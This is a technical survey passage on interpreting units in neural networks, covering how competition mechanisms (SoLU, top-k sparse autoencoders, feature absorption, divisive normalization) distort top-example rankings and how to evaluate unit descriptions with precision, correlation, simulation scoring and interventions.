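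The control model in the blind test had the normalization step but not SoLU, and its share of interpretable units was about halfway between those of the other two 16-layer models. Normalization alone may therefore account for part of the improvement.

In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues said they had become more pessimistic about judging units by their top examples. Top examples show whether a unit responds to a single thing when it is strongly active, and the researchers had hoped this would indicate how the unit behaves in general. Later experiments made them doubt this, particularly for networks designed to have clean top examples. SoLU models are such networks, so the rise from 35% to 60% applies to strong activations and may not hold for weaker ones.

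Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, added SoLU and normalization to small convolutional networks for images. Accuracy fell by nearly 50% in networks built like MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, and by about 1% in one built like ConvNeXt. The researchers conclude that the MobileNet designs rely on overlapping features and the ConvNeXt design does not. Accuracy is indirect evidence for this, since the added step also changes the magnitude of each block's output. It also doesn't show whether the units became easier to describe.

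### Explaining away in sparse coding

In sparse coding, units compete to account for the input. Each unit has a pattern, and the method looks for activations that rebuild the input as a sum of patterns while keeping most activations at zero. It minimizes

½ × (error of the rebuilt input)² + λ × (sum of the activations' absolute values)

where a larger λ leaves fewer units active. If one unit's pattern already accounts for part of the input, a similar unit has nothing left to contribute. Statisticians call this explaining away.

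Kim, Onweller and colleagues (2020), in *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding*, use a procedure that works in small steps. Each unit has an internal value that rises with the match between its pattern and the input. Once the value passes a threshold, the unit becomes active and inhibits the others:

inhibition of a unit = sum over the other active units of (similarity of the two patterns × the other unit's activation)

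Take two units, A and B, whose patterns have length 1 and a similarity of 0.9. Leaving out the small reduction that λ causes, the procedure settles on these activations:

| Input | Match with A | Match with B | Activation of A | Activation of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's pattern at full strength | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| B's pattern at half strength | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

When the input is A's pattern, A inhibits B by 0.9 × 1, which cancels B's match. B's activation is therefore 0 for an input that matches it at 0.9, but 0.5 for an input that matches it at only 0.5. A zero means the pattern is missing or other units have already accounted for it. A high rank means the unit contributes a lot to the rebuilt input.

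Kim and colleagues compared 128 sparse coding units with the 128 filters of a convolutional autoencoder, training both on 1,000 charts and graphs. For one patch of a chart, only 5 of the sparse coding units were active, while all the autoencoder's filters responded. The autoencoder's filters for red and blue diagonal lines responded almost identically to a whole chart, whereas the matching sparse coding units responded only where the image closely fitted their patterns. Sparse coding penalizes activity, so the small number of active units is expected. The better separation of red from blue is more informative, although the example comes from one chart and two hand-picked pairs.

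A unit's activation can also be high when part of the pattern is missing from the input. In *Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model*, Bowren, Sanchez-Giraldo and Schwartz (2021) modeled an early visual area and compared two versions of the model's last stage, one using sparse coding and the other using fixed filters. With a large λ, only a few units could be active, so each had to account for more of the image. The sparse coding version then filled in deleted regions better than the filters did, but it was worse at classifying images. An image high in a unit's top list may therefore show only part of what the unit represents, with the model supplying the rest.

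### Keeping only the k largest latents

In current research on describing units, competition probably occurs most often in top-k sparse autoencoders, which keep only the k largest latents for each input. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Typical values of k are between 32 and 150, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

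With k = 2 and three latents, pre-activations of (6, 5, 4) become (6, 5, 0), and pre-activations of (0.5, 0.3, 1) become (0.5, 0, 1). The third latent has a higher activation on the second input, even though its evidence is stronger on the first. An activation of zero can therefore mean either that the latent had little evidence or that at least k others had more. Unlike SoLU, the selection leaves the surviving values unchanged, so inputs with non-zero activations are in the right order and the top list can be wrong only by leaving inputs out. The inputs ranked high are those where the latent's evidence was strong and also among the k strongest for that input.

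The omissions are most likely for complicated inputs. A photograph of a busy street may contain far more than k recognizable things. A photograph of a single cup may contain fewer than k, so latents that barely relate to the photograph can still have non-zero activations. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that using the same number of latents for every input is probably not ideal.

They also report that the selection makes randomly chosen examples of a latent look more consistent, because it sets small activations to zero. When they described latents by short patterns of words, the patterns accounted for more than 1.5 times as many of the activations as in a comparable ReLU autoencoder, with only a slight loss of precision. As with SoLU, this could mean that the latents are more specific, or that the competition has removed weak responses that didn't fit the patterns.

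A variant called BatchTopK keeps the kB largest values across a batch of B inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this rule in training and then replaces it with a fixed threshold, which makes whether an image activates a latent independent of the other images in its batch. Under the training rule, shuffling the probe set could change a latent's top list.

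Some latents are zero for every input. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguish latents whose pre-activations are always negative from those whose pre-activations are sometimes positive but never reach the top k. They trace both to a constant offset in the network under study. If one of the network's units always has a value of about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1, a weight of 0.01 on that unit raises a latent's pre-activation by about 10 on every input, and a weight of −0.01 lowers it by the same amount. The content of the input then has little effect on whether the latent is active.

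They measure the offset by γ, the size of the network's average activations divided by the size of their variation. Before training, the share of latents that stay at zero on all of 100,000 inputs is approximately

share with only negative pre-activations = Φ(−4.26 / γ)

share that never reach the top k = Φ(t − 4.26 / γ)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve that also appears in GELU, and t is the value that only k out of n latents would exceed by chance. With γ = 15, k = 64 and n = 8,192, about 39% of latents never rise above zero and about 98% never reach the top 64, a figure that includes the 39%. Across 454 combinations of models and layers, γ predicted which had the most inactive latents (rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89). Subtracting the average activations first removed most of the problem. In the protein model ESM3, it cut the share of inactive latents at the start of training from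 83% to almost none.

A latent that is always zero has no effect on the reconstructed activations, and if it has been inactive since the start of training, its direction is still close to random. A researcher could still sort inputs by its pre-activations, and the top inputs might look coherent, as they often do for random directions.

### When a specific latent replaces a general one

Competition during training can also leave a gap in what a latent responds to. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a latent in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The latent detects words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it is inactive for "short", where a latent specific to that word is active instead. They call this feature absorption.

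The autoencoder's training objective rewards a specific latent for replacing a general one on some inputs. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the network's activations for the word "short" contain both. With a latent for each direction, the autoencoder needs two active latents with activations of 1, for a total of 2. If the "short" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the same activations alone, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, while the "starts with S" latent stays inactive. The reconstruction is equally accurate but uses fewer active latents and a smaller total activation.

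Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy autoencoder with four features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, each latent learned one feature. When they changed the data so that one feature occurred only alongside a more common one, the latent for the common feature stopped responding whenever the rarer feature was present.

They also showed that the language model itself uses the absorbed information. The "short" latent points about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the general latent does, but its activation is about five times as high, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When they first removed the part of the latent that points toward "starts with S", removing the rest no longer had a significant effect.

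An input ranks high for a general latent only if the feature is present and no specific latent has absorbed it, so a zero can mean either that the feature is absent or that a specific latent has absorbed it. Readers can't see this problem in the top examples, because a list of 20 words starting with S looks complete without "short". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including top-k designs, and found it more often in those with more latents or fewer active at a time. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent dominates. *SAEBench* (2025) extends the measure to partial absorption and to cases where several latents share the absorbed feature.

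Partial absorption affects the order of the top list as well as its contents. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) linked general latents to specific ones, such as tennis to tennis racket, in autoencoders trained on image networks, and checked whether the two rose and fell together. In an ordinary top-k autoencoder, the general latent tended to be weaker when the specific one was stronger. A photograph with a large, clear racket could then rank lower for "tennis" than one with only a vague suggestion of the game, so the top examples of a general latent may be unusual.

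Some of the mismatch could be legitimate. In their example, a picture of an egg may be better evidence for "egg" than for "chicken". The links were also based on how often latents were active together, which excludes pairs where absorption is complete. The results therefore cover partial absorption and provide little evidence about how common complete absorption is in images.

### Dividing by the activity of neighboring neurons

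Neurons in the visual cortex also suppress one another. Kim, Daniali and colleagues (2020), in *The Selectivity and Competition of the Mind's Eye in Visual Perception*, summarize evidence that neurons in V1 reduce each other's responses, and that neurons selective for different objects inhibit each other. Neuroscientists often model this kind of suppression as divisive normalization, which divides a neuron's drive (the strength of its input before suppression) by the combined drive of a pool of neurons. A common form is

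response = d² / (σ² + sum of d² over the pool)

where d is a neuron's drive, the pool includes the neuron itself, and σ is a constant that keeps the response small when all the drives are weak.

With σ = 1 and the drives from the SoLU example, the weaker drive again produces the larger response. A neuron with a drive of 4 next to one with a drive of 5 has a response of 16 / (1 + 16 + 25), or 0.38. With a drive of 3 and no active neighbors, its response is 9 / (1 + 9), or 0.90. A high rank therefore means a strong drive compared with the rest of the pool.

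Division can't turn a positive response into zero, so a zero in this model means no drive. But a neuron with a drive of 1 and neighbors whose squared drives add up to 100 has a response of about 0.01, which a researcher could not distinguish from silence in a real recording without many repetitions. Strong responses are also hard to tell apart. Doubling the drive of an isolated neuron from 3 to 6 raises its response only from 0.90 to 0.97, so small random variations can decide the order of the images that excite it most.

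If all neurons in an area share one pool, the images that excite the pool most will suppress every neuron in the area. A single shared pool therefore can't explain Franke and colleagues' finding that specific features suppress individual macaque neurons.

### Comparing values before and after the competition

The most direct remedy is to record a unit's value on both sides of the competition, sort the probe set by each, and look at the inputs whose rank changes most. The possible combinations are:

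| Before | After | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Strong evidence and no stronger rivals |
| High | Low | Strong evidence, but stronger rivals |
| Low | High | Weak evidence, amplified because little else was active |
| Low | Low | Little evidence, or a feature that another latent absorbed during training |

The obvious dog with its owner belongs in the second row, and the faint dog belongs in the third once normalization is included. A description of what the unit detects should account for its values before the competition, while a description of what it passes on to the rest of the network should account for its values afterward, including any normalization. The activation in a SoLU network is neither of these, because it comes after the competition but before normalization.

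In a top-k autoencoder, the values before the competition are the pre-activations. Gao and colleagues used these to test whether single latents could identify known features in 61 labeled datasets. Pre-activations take much more space to store than activations, because an autoencoder with 16 million latents has 16 million pre-activations per token but only k non-zero activations. A researcher would normally store them only for the latents under study.

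A fixed threshold can also replace the selection. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) does this after training, with one threshold for all latents, set so that an average of k are active per token. Each latent's activation then no longer depends on the others. In the example with three latents, a threshold of 2 would keep the third latent's evidence of 4 and remove its evidence of 1, which corrects the reversal. However, Gao and colleagues found that a fixed threshold matched top-k selection at reconstructing the network's activations only if it let through no more latents, on average, than were active in training.

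An experimenter can't read a neuron's drive directly from its firing rate, but can test for suppression by showing the preferred feature alone and then adding other objects without changing the feature. If the response falls, something in the added objects suppresses the neuron, though the test can't distinguish division by the activity of a pool of neurons from a more specific connection.

Pre-activations may not reveal absorption, because the autoencoder has learned the exception in the latent's weights. The general latent's pre-activation for "short" can be low even though the network's activations contain "starts with S". Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the latent with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations to detect the same concept. If the probe responds strongly, the latent doesn't, and another active latent points partly in the probe's direction,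 absorption is the likely cause. Training the probe requires labeled examples, so a researcher needs a candidate description before looking for its exceptions.

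## Testing a description across the whole range of responses

A description is useful if it lets someone predict how a unit will respond to new inputs. Researchers first tested such predictions without verbal descriptions, by showing people the images that excite and suppress a unit most and asking them to judge new ones.

### Predicting responses from reference images

On one side of the screen, Borowski and colleagues showed participants the images that activate a channel most, and on the other side, the images that activate it least. Two new photographs appeared in the middle. Participants had to choose the one that activates the channel more strongly, a design called a forced choice because they could not skip the question. They also rated their confidence before learning the right answer.

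The accuracies of 92% with real reference images and 82% with synthesized ones come from ten participants. A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the reference images. Participants who saw only the most activating image were right 73% of the time with real images and 64% with synthesized ones. With nine images from each end of the range, they were right 91% and 72% of the time. Showing more images and including the low end both tended to help. Gondur and colleagues found no clear benefit from bottom images for units in ResNet-50, and the choice of test images may explain the difference. One of the two photographs in the earlier experiment always came from the low end, so participants could also recognize it by its similarity to the low references.

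People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Accuracy was only slightly higher for channels that researchers had picked as easy to interpret than for random ones, so the appealing examples in publications may not be very unusual in this respect. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants got the answer right, and couldn't explain how the participants did it. A participant can notice that a photograph looks more like one group than the other without being able to say what the channel responds to. High accuracy therefore shows that the images are informative, but not that anyone could use them to write a correct description.

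Choosing between whole photographs also doesn't show whether people know which part of a photograph matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with one square region covered. One copy had the square where it lowers the activation most, and the other had it where it lowers the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the channel more strongly. They were right 60% of the time without reference images and 66% to 68% of the time with them, whether the references were real, synthesized or a mixture. Synthesized images should have helped more than real ones, because their main claimed advantage is that they isolate what drives the channel. The small gain from any kind of reference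 suggests that people often can't tell which feature of a top image is responsible for the activation, and a description has to name that feature.

### Larger models and less extreme images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the original task with 767 units from nine image networks. They recruited participants online and kept 76,000 responses that passed their quality checks. The networks had 6.8 million to 89 million weights and were trained on 1 million to 400 million images. One might expect larger networks to be easier to understand, since they have more units and less need for superposition.

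Participants answered correctly about 80% of the time when they saw real reference images, and their accuracy differed little between networks. It was slightly lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet, the nearly ten-year-old network in the original experiment. The researchers had planned the study to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller effect of scale. The largest network they tested was also far smaller than the largest vision model of the time, which they couldn't test because its developers hadn't released it.

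The more important result came when Zimmermann and colleagues tested two of the networks with less extreme photographs. They kept the same extreme reference images but took the test photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations instead of from the very end. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthesized references it was close to chance. An image at the 99th percentile is still a strong example. In a collection of a million images, it activates the unit more than about 990,000 others do, though about 10,000 rank above it.

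The units' activations formed a single smooth distribution, without a separate peak at the top. Zimmermann and colleagues take this as a sign that the harder photographs produce the same kind of response as the easy ones. This is plausible but not certain, because a unit could have two roles whose activations overlap in strength and still form one smooth curve. The units that people predicted well in the easy task weren't necessarily the ones they predicted well in the harder task, so researchers can't use the easy task to pick out units they understand in general.

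The researchers also found no shortcut for identifying understandable units. Neither units that respond to few images nor units that respond to one small region of an image were easier to predict than others. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

### Why matching the top examples measures only recall

When researchers evaluate written descriptions, they usually show people a unit's top images and ask whether the description fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only recall:

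recall = share of the inputs that activate the unit that fit the description

precision = share of the inputs that fit the description that activate the unit

Suppose a probe set of 50,000 images includes 5,000 images of dogs, and a unit has an activation of 1 for 100 photographs of poodles and 0 for everything else. A researcher describes the unit as "dog". Every image that activates the unit shows a dog, so the description has a recall of 100%, and every rater who saw the top images would approve it. But only 100 of the 5,000 dog images activate the unit, so the description has a precision of 2%.

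The correlation coefficient takes both kinds of error into account. Let a(x) be the unit's activation, and let c(x) be 1 if the description fits input x and 0 if it doesn't. Then

correlation = average of (a(x) − mean of a) × (c(x) − mean of c) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of c)

Here the means are 0.002 and 0.1, and the standard deviations are about 0.0447 and 0.3. The average product is 0.002 − 0.002 × 0.1, or 0.0018, so the correlation is 0.0018 / (0.0447 × 0.3), or about 0.13. Other descriptions of the same unit would score as follows, assuming that 20,000 of the images show animals and 20 of the poodles are black:

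| Description | Images it fits | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 50,000 | 100% | 0.2% | Undefined |
| Animal | 20,000 | 100% | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| Dog | 5,000 | 100% | 2% | 0.13 |
| Poodle | 100 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Black poodle | 20 | 20% | 100% | 0.45 |

Recall alone can't separate the first four descriptions. It even gives full marks to "photograph", which fits every image and so predicts nothing.

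A description can name the right thing and still have a correlation below 1. If the poodles' activations were spread evenly between 0 and 10 instead of all being 1, "poodle" would have a correlation of only about 0.87, because a yes-or-no label doesn't show how strongly each poodle activates the unit. Small, irregular responses to other images would lower it further. The correlation is most useful for comparing descriptions of the same unit, because the highest score a single label could achieve differs between units.

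### Simulation scoring

A model can also make the predictions. In simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, a simulator receives only the description and predicts the unit's activation on each input. Oikarinen and Weng later adapted it to images, with SigLIP as the simulator. If s(x) is the predicted activation, the score is

score = average of (a(x) − mean of a) × (s(x) − mean of s) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of s)

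This is the same correlation as before, with a graded prediction in place of a yes-or-no label. The scale of the predictions doesn't matter, so doubling them all leaves the score unchanged. Take a poodle unit with graded responses and four test images:

| Image | Actual activation | Predicted from "dog" | Predicted from "poodle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle, close up | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Poodle, far away | 6 | 8 | 8 |
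| Beagle | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The description "dog" scores 0.54 and "poodle" scores 0.94. If the beagle were left out of the test inputs, both would score 0.92. The score therefore depends on whether the test inputs include cases where the competing descriptions disagree.

The original version of simulation scoring often lacked such cases. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They scored each description on ten texts, five that activated the neuron most and five random ones. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". The error appears only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or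 about 0.5%, so the wrong description would almost always get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, placing them in the top 0.6%. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit each description, and checked whether these activated the neuron. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the description. The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. One neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

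The descriptions did much better than descriptions paired with random neurons, which had an F1 of zero. The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero as a response, so some of the missing recall probably comes from faint activations that no short description would cover. The low precision is harder to explain this way, because a neuron that isn't active at all for "Thursday" is not a detector of days of the week.

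Vague wording makes any such test less certain. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contained the phrase "related to", and others were worded like "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not predict a response to question marks. A tester has to decide, and the decision affects both precision and recall.

### A crowdsourced study of ordinary images

Human raters can also judge images from the whole activation range, but this is expensive because most concepts are rare. Oikarinen and colleagues set out to measure the correlation for descriptions across ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. At $0.004 per judgment, having three people judge every image would cost $600 per description. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the published version of the study, they reduced this to $2.16 by showing raters fewer images and making better use of their answers.

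A random sample of 180 images has about a 70% chance of containing none of the 100 poodles, which would make the correlation impossible to estimate. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and gives them less weight to compensate. The most informative images are those that contribute most to the correlation, such as strongly activating images that contain the concept. The researchers know the activations but not yet which images contain the concept, so they use SigLIP's estimates to choose the probabilities q₀(x). They then mix these with equal probabilities for all N images:

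q(x) = 0.8 × q₀(x) + 0.2 / N

weight of x = (1 / N) / q(x)

An image 50 times as likely to be drawn as in a random sample gets a weight of 1/50. Because q(x) is never below 0.2/N, no image can have a weight above 5. This limits the error when SigLIP fails to detect a poodle that the raters find. Importance sampling reduced the number of images needed for the same accuracy by a factor of about 13.

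The other problem was that raters made mistakes about 23% of the time. (An earlier version of the study, from 2025, had put the figure at 13%, based on fewer neurons.) If a concept is rare, most "yes" answers are then wrong. Suppose two of three raters see a poodle in an image, and only 5% of images contain one. A majority vote would count the poodle as present. Bayes' rule compares the two explanations:

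poodle present: 0.05 × 0.77 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.0068

poodle absent: 0.95 × 0.23 × 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.0387

The probability that there is a poodle is 0.0068 / (0.0068 + 0.0387), or about 15%. The researchers use this probability instead of a yes or no. They can also replace the fixed starting probability of 5% with SigLIP's estimate for the image.

Together, the two techniques cut the estimated cost of evaluating 1,000 descriptions from about $90,000 to $2,160. The 2025 version reported a larger saving, from $108,000 to $720, but used half as many images per description and two raters instead of three. Even with the larger sample, the researchers expected each estimated correlation to be off by 20% to 25% on average, so individual neurons' scores are much less reliable than averages over many neurons.

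They compared five methods on 100 random neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. One method not covered so far is INVERT, which chooses the class label that best separates strongly activating images from the rest. Linear explanations could use only one concept, to make the comparison fair. The average correlations, including those from human ratings without SigLIP's estimates as a starting point, were:

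| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | Average | Average without SigLIP's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanations | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.117 | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.113 | 0.072 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.104 | 0.085 |

Linear explanations ranked first in both columns of averages, but their lead is less certain than it appears in the third column. The method uses SigLIP to choose its concepts, so combining the ratings with SigLIP's estimates may favor it. Without those estimates, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant for either network. The same research group also developed three of the five methods, including linear explanations.

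The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) reports a check that needs no raters. For every method except MAIA, the researchers used the descriptions to find the ResNet-50 neuron that should best recognize each class in a new set of images, then tested these neurons as classifiers. Linear explanations again did best, with an average AUROC of 0.787 on ten everyday categories, compared with 0.763 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.697 for Describe-and-Dissect. This supports the ranking of the four methods tested, although the top method's lead is small.

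Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the weak results of MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect to two problems. The methods focus on strongly activating images, which makes their descriptions too specific, and the quality of those descriptions is inconsistent. Better language models might make the descriptions more consistent. In the 2025 version, the two methods ran on GPT-4o and a small Llama model, both from 2024. The methods might also do better on sparse autoencoder latents, which tend to have narrower roles.

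Even the best average correlation is only about 0.2, partly because each method was restricted to one concept. In an automatic evaluation with SigLIP as the simulator, linear explanations for ResNet-50 scored 0.24 with one concept and 0.38 with their usual four or five. Even a correlation of 0.38 leaves most of the variation in activation unexplained.

Automatic evaluation is a reasonable substitute when money is short. According to the supplement, SigLIP alone is the better choice when the budget covers fewer than about 100 human judgments per description. Combining SigLIP with human judgments works best between 100 and 1,000, and human judgments alone work best above that.

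### Changing the unit's activation

A description can predict a unit's activations well even if the network never uses the unit as the description implies. Huang and colleagues tested this with interchange interventions, which replace a unit's activation on one input with its activation on another.

GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. To test whether a neuron represents the year, the researchers record its activation on "The year after 2000 is" and substitute that value when the model processes the 2023 prompt. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001. This is a stricter test than ablation, because switching a neuron off can disrupt the answer for many reasons, but only a few neurons should be able to change it to a particular wrong answer.

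Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron had the predicted effect, so they swapped groups. For concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, they selected the neurons with the highest-scoring descriptions that mentioned the concept, then counted how often the swap produced the predicted answer. These neurons did about as well as randomly chosen ones, except for numbers, where they did better. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept in the test sentences did far better than either group. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect.

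Without that last comparison, the failure might only have meant that no small group of neurons carries these concepts. The comparison shows that more influential neurons existed and that the descriptions were a poor guide to finding them. It isn't entirely fair, because the researchers used the test sentences themselves to choose the better group. A neuron's response to numbers may also serve a different task from the one they tested. The results are evidence against using such descriptions to decide which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence about whether the descriptions correctly state what excites each neuron.

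### Descriptions from the weights

If the probe set and the describing model both introduce errors, another option is to do without them. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, describe units from the network's weights with a method called WeightLens. It works on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same activations. For each latent, the method has three steps:

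1. Calculate how strongly every token in the model's vocabulary would excite the latent according to the weights alone, and keep those that stand out by at least 4 standard deviations.
2. Find latents in earlier layers with unusually strong connections to this one, and add the tokens from their descriptions.
3. Run each of these tokens through the model and keep only those that activate the latent.

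The last step is necessary because many strong connections in the weights have no effect when the model processes real text. The tokens that remain form the description. At least one token remained for 59% of the latents in GPT-2 Small, 33% in Gemma 2 2B and 25% in Llama 3.2 1B. The other latents mostly depend on context, so no single token describes them.

The researchers compared WeightLens descriptions with ones based on top-activating examples. When a language model wrote new texts from each description, the texts based on WeightLens activated the latents at least as reliably. But the descriptions from top examples covered more of the inputs that activated each latent. Reading the weights therefore tends to give good precision but lower recall. It also works best on latents that are easier to describe, since those without a validated token had worse descriptions from top examples too.

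Golimblevskaia and colleagues also measured whether changing a latent's activation moved the output in the direction its description implied. The effects were small for every method. The researchers suggest that several latents have similar functions, so changing one makes little difference, and that changing groups of latents would be a better test.

### Sampling from the top or across the range

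The examples given to a language model affect how broadly it describes a unit. Suppose a unit responds strongly to "pizza" and weakly to other Italian food, which accounts for 80% of the texts that activate it. The model will write "pizza" if it is given only the top examples, but may write "Italian food" if it is given examples from the whole range.

Which description scores better depends on the test examples. In a test with 100 activating texts from all activation levels and 100 texts that don't activate the unit, "pizza" matches 20 of the activating texts and none of the others, so its accuracy is 60%. If "Italian food" matches all 100 activating texts and 5 of the others, its accuracy is 97.5%. If the activating texts came only from the highest levels, both descriptions would match all of them, and "pizza" would score slightly higher because it matches none of the non-activating texts.

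Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found this pattern in the latents of sparse autoencoders in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They tested each description on ten examples from each tenth of the latent's activation range and 100 that didn't activate it. Descriptions written from the top examples were more concise than those written from a broader sample and better at excluding texts that didn't activate the latent, but they missed more of the texts that did. The share they missed also rose faster as the activation weakened. A test on only the strongest examples would not have revealed this rise.

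Sampling at random from all activating inputs doesn't work well either, because weak activations usually far outnumber strong ones. Golimblevskaia and colleagues divide the activations into 20 bins and weight each activation by 1/n^0.9, where n is the number of activations in its bin. A bin of 10,000 activations then has a total weight of 10,000^0.1, or about 2.5, and a bin of 10 has a total weight of 10^0.1, or about 1.3. The large bin therefore supplies about twice as many examples as the small one, instead of 1,000 times as many.

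They recommend covering the full range of responses, but their best scores came from top examples. Those examples came from a text collection of 2.3 billion tokens, while the broader sample came from one of 24 million. The larger collection could easily explain the higher scores, so their results don't show which kind of sampling is better.

Researchers still write descriptions both from the strongest activations alone and from the whole range. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses the ten sentences that activate a latent most, while *DECODE* (2026) uses five examples from each quarter of the activation range. Tests of descriptions are more likely to cover the range. In the fuzzing score, for example, a model receives texts with some tokens highlighted and predicts whether those tokens should activate the unit. The activating texts come from different levels of activation. Neuronpedia,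 a website for exploring network units, lists this score as *eleuther_fuzz*. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* also finds that such procedural choices account for most of the variation in description scores, so scores from studies with different procedures are hard to compare.

Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SuperActivators*, argue that only the extreme high end of the activation range carries reliable information about a concept. If so, a description that fails on weak activations may be missing only noise. La Rosa and colleagues' default labels for the lowest band of activations fit this view, but their specific labels for the middle bands do not. Whether weaker activations are informative probably varies between units, and a researcher can check by measuring how well a description predicts activations at each level separately.

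### A procedure for checking a unit

For a single unit, a practical check could go as follows:

1. Before writing a description, set aside part of the probe set for testing, along with some inputs from a different source.
2. Collect about 20 activating examples from the remaining inputs, five from each quarter of the unit's activation range. Add the lowest examples only if inputs can push the unit below its baseline. Write the description from these.
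3. Think of inputs on which the description could fail. For "poodle", these might include other curly-haired dogs, a sheep, a shaved poodle and a drawing of a poodle. Run them through the network.
4. Ask people who have seen only the description to judge test inputs chosen by importance sampling, or use a simulator if that is too expensive. Calculate precision, recall and correlation. Low precision usually means that the description is too broad, and low recall that it is too narrow or that the unit has another role.
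5. Compare the same judgments with the activations of other units and of random directions. If the description predicts those just as well, it doesn't distinguish this unit.
6. Remove the described feature from several inputs that activate the unit, then restore it and remove something else. Only the first change should lower the activation much.
7. Ablate the unit, or swap its activation between two inputs, and check whether the output changes as the description implies. If it doesn't, the description may still be right about what excites the unit, but there is no evidence that the network uses the unit for that purpose.
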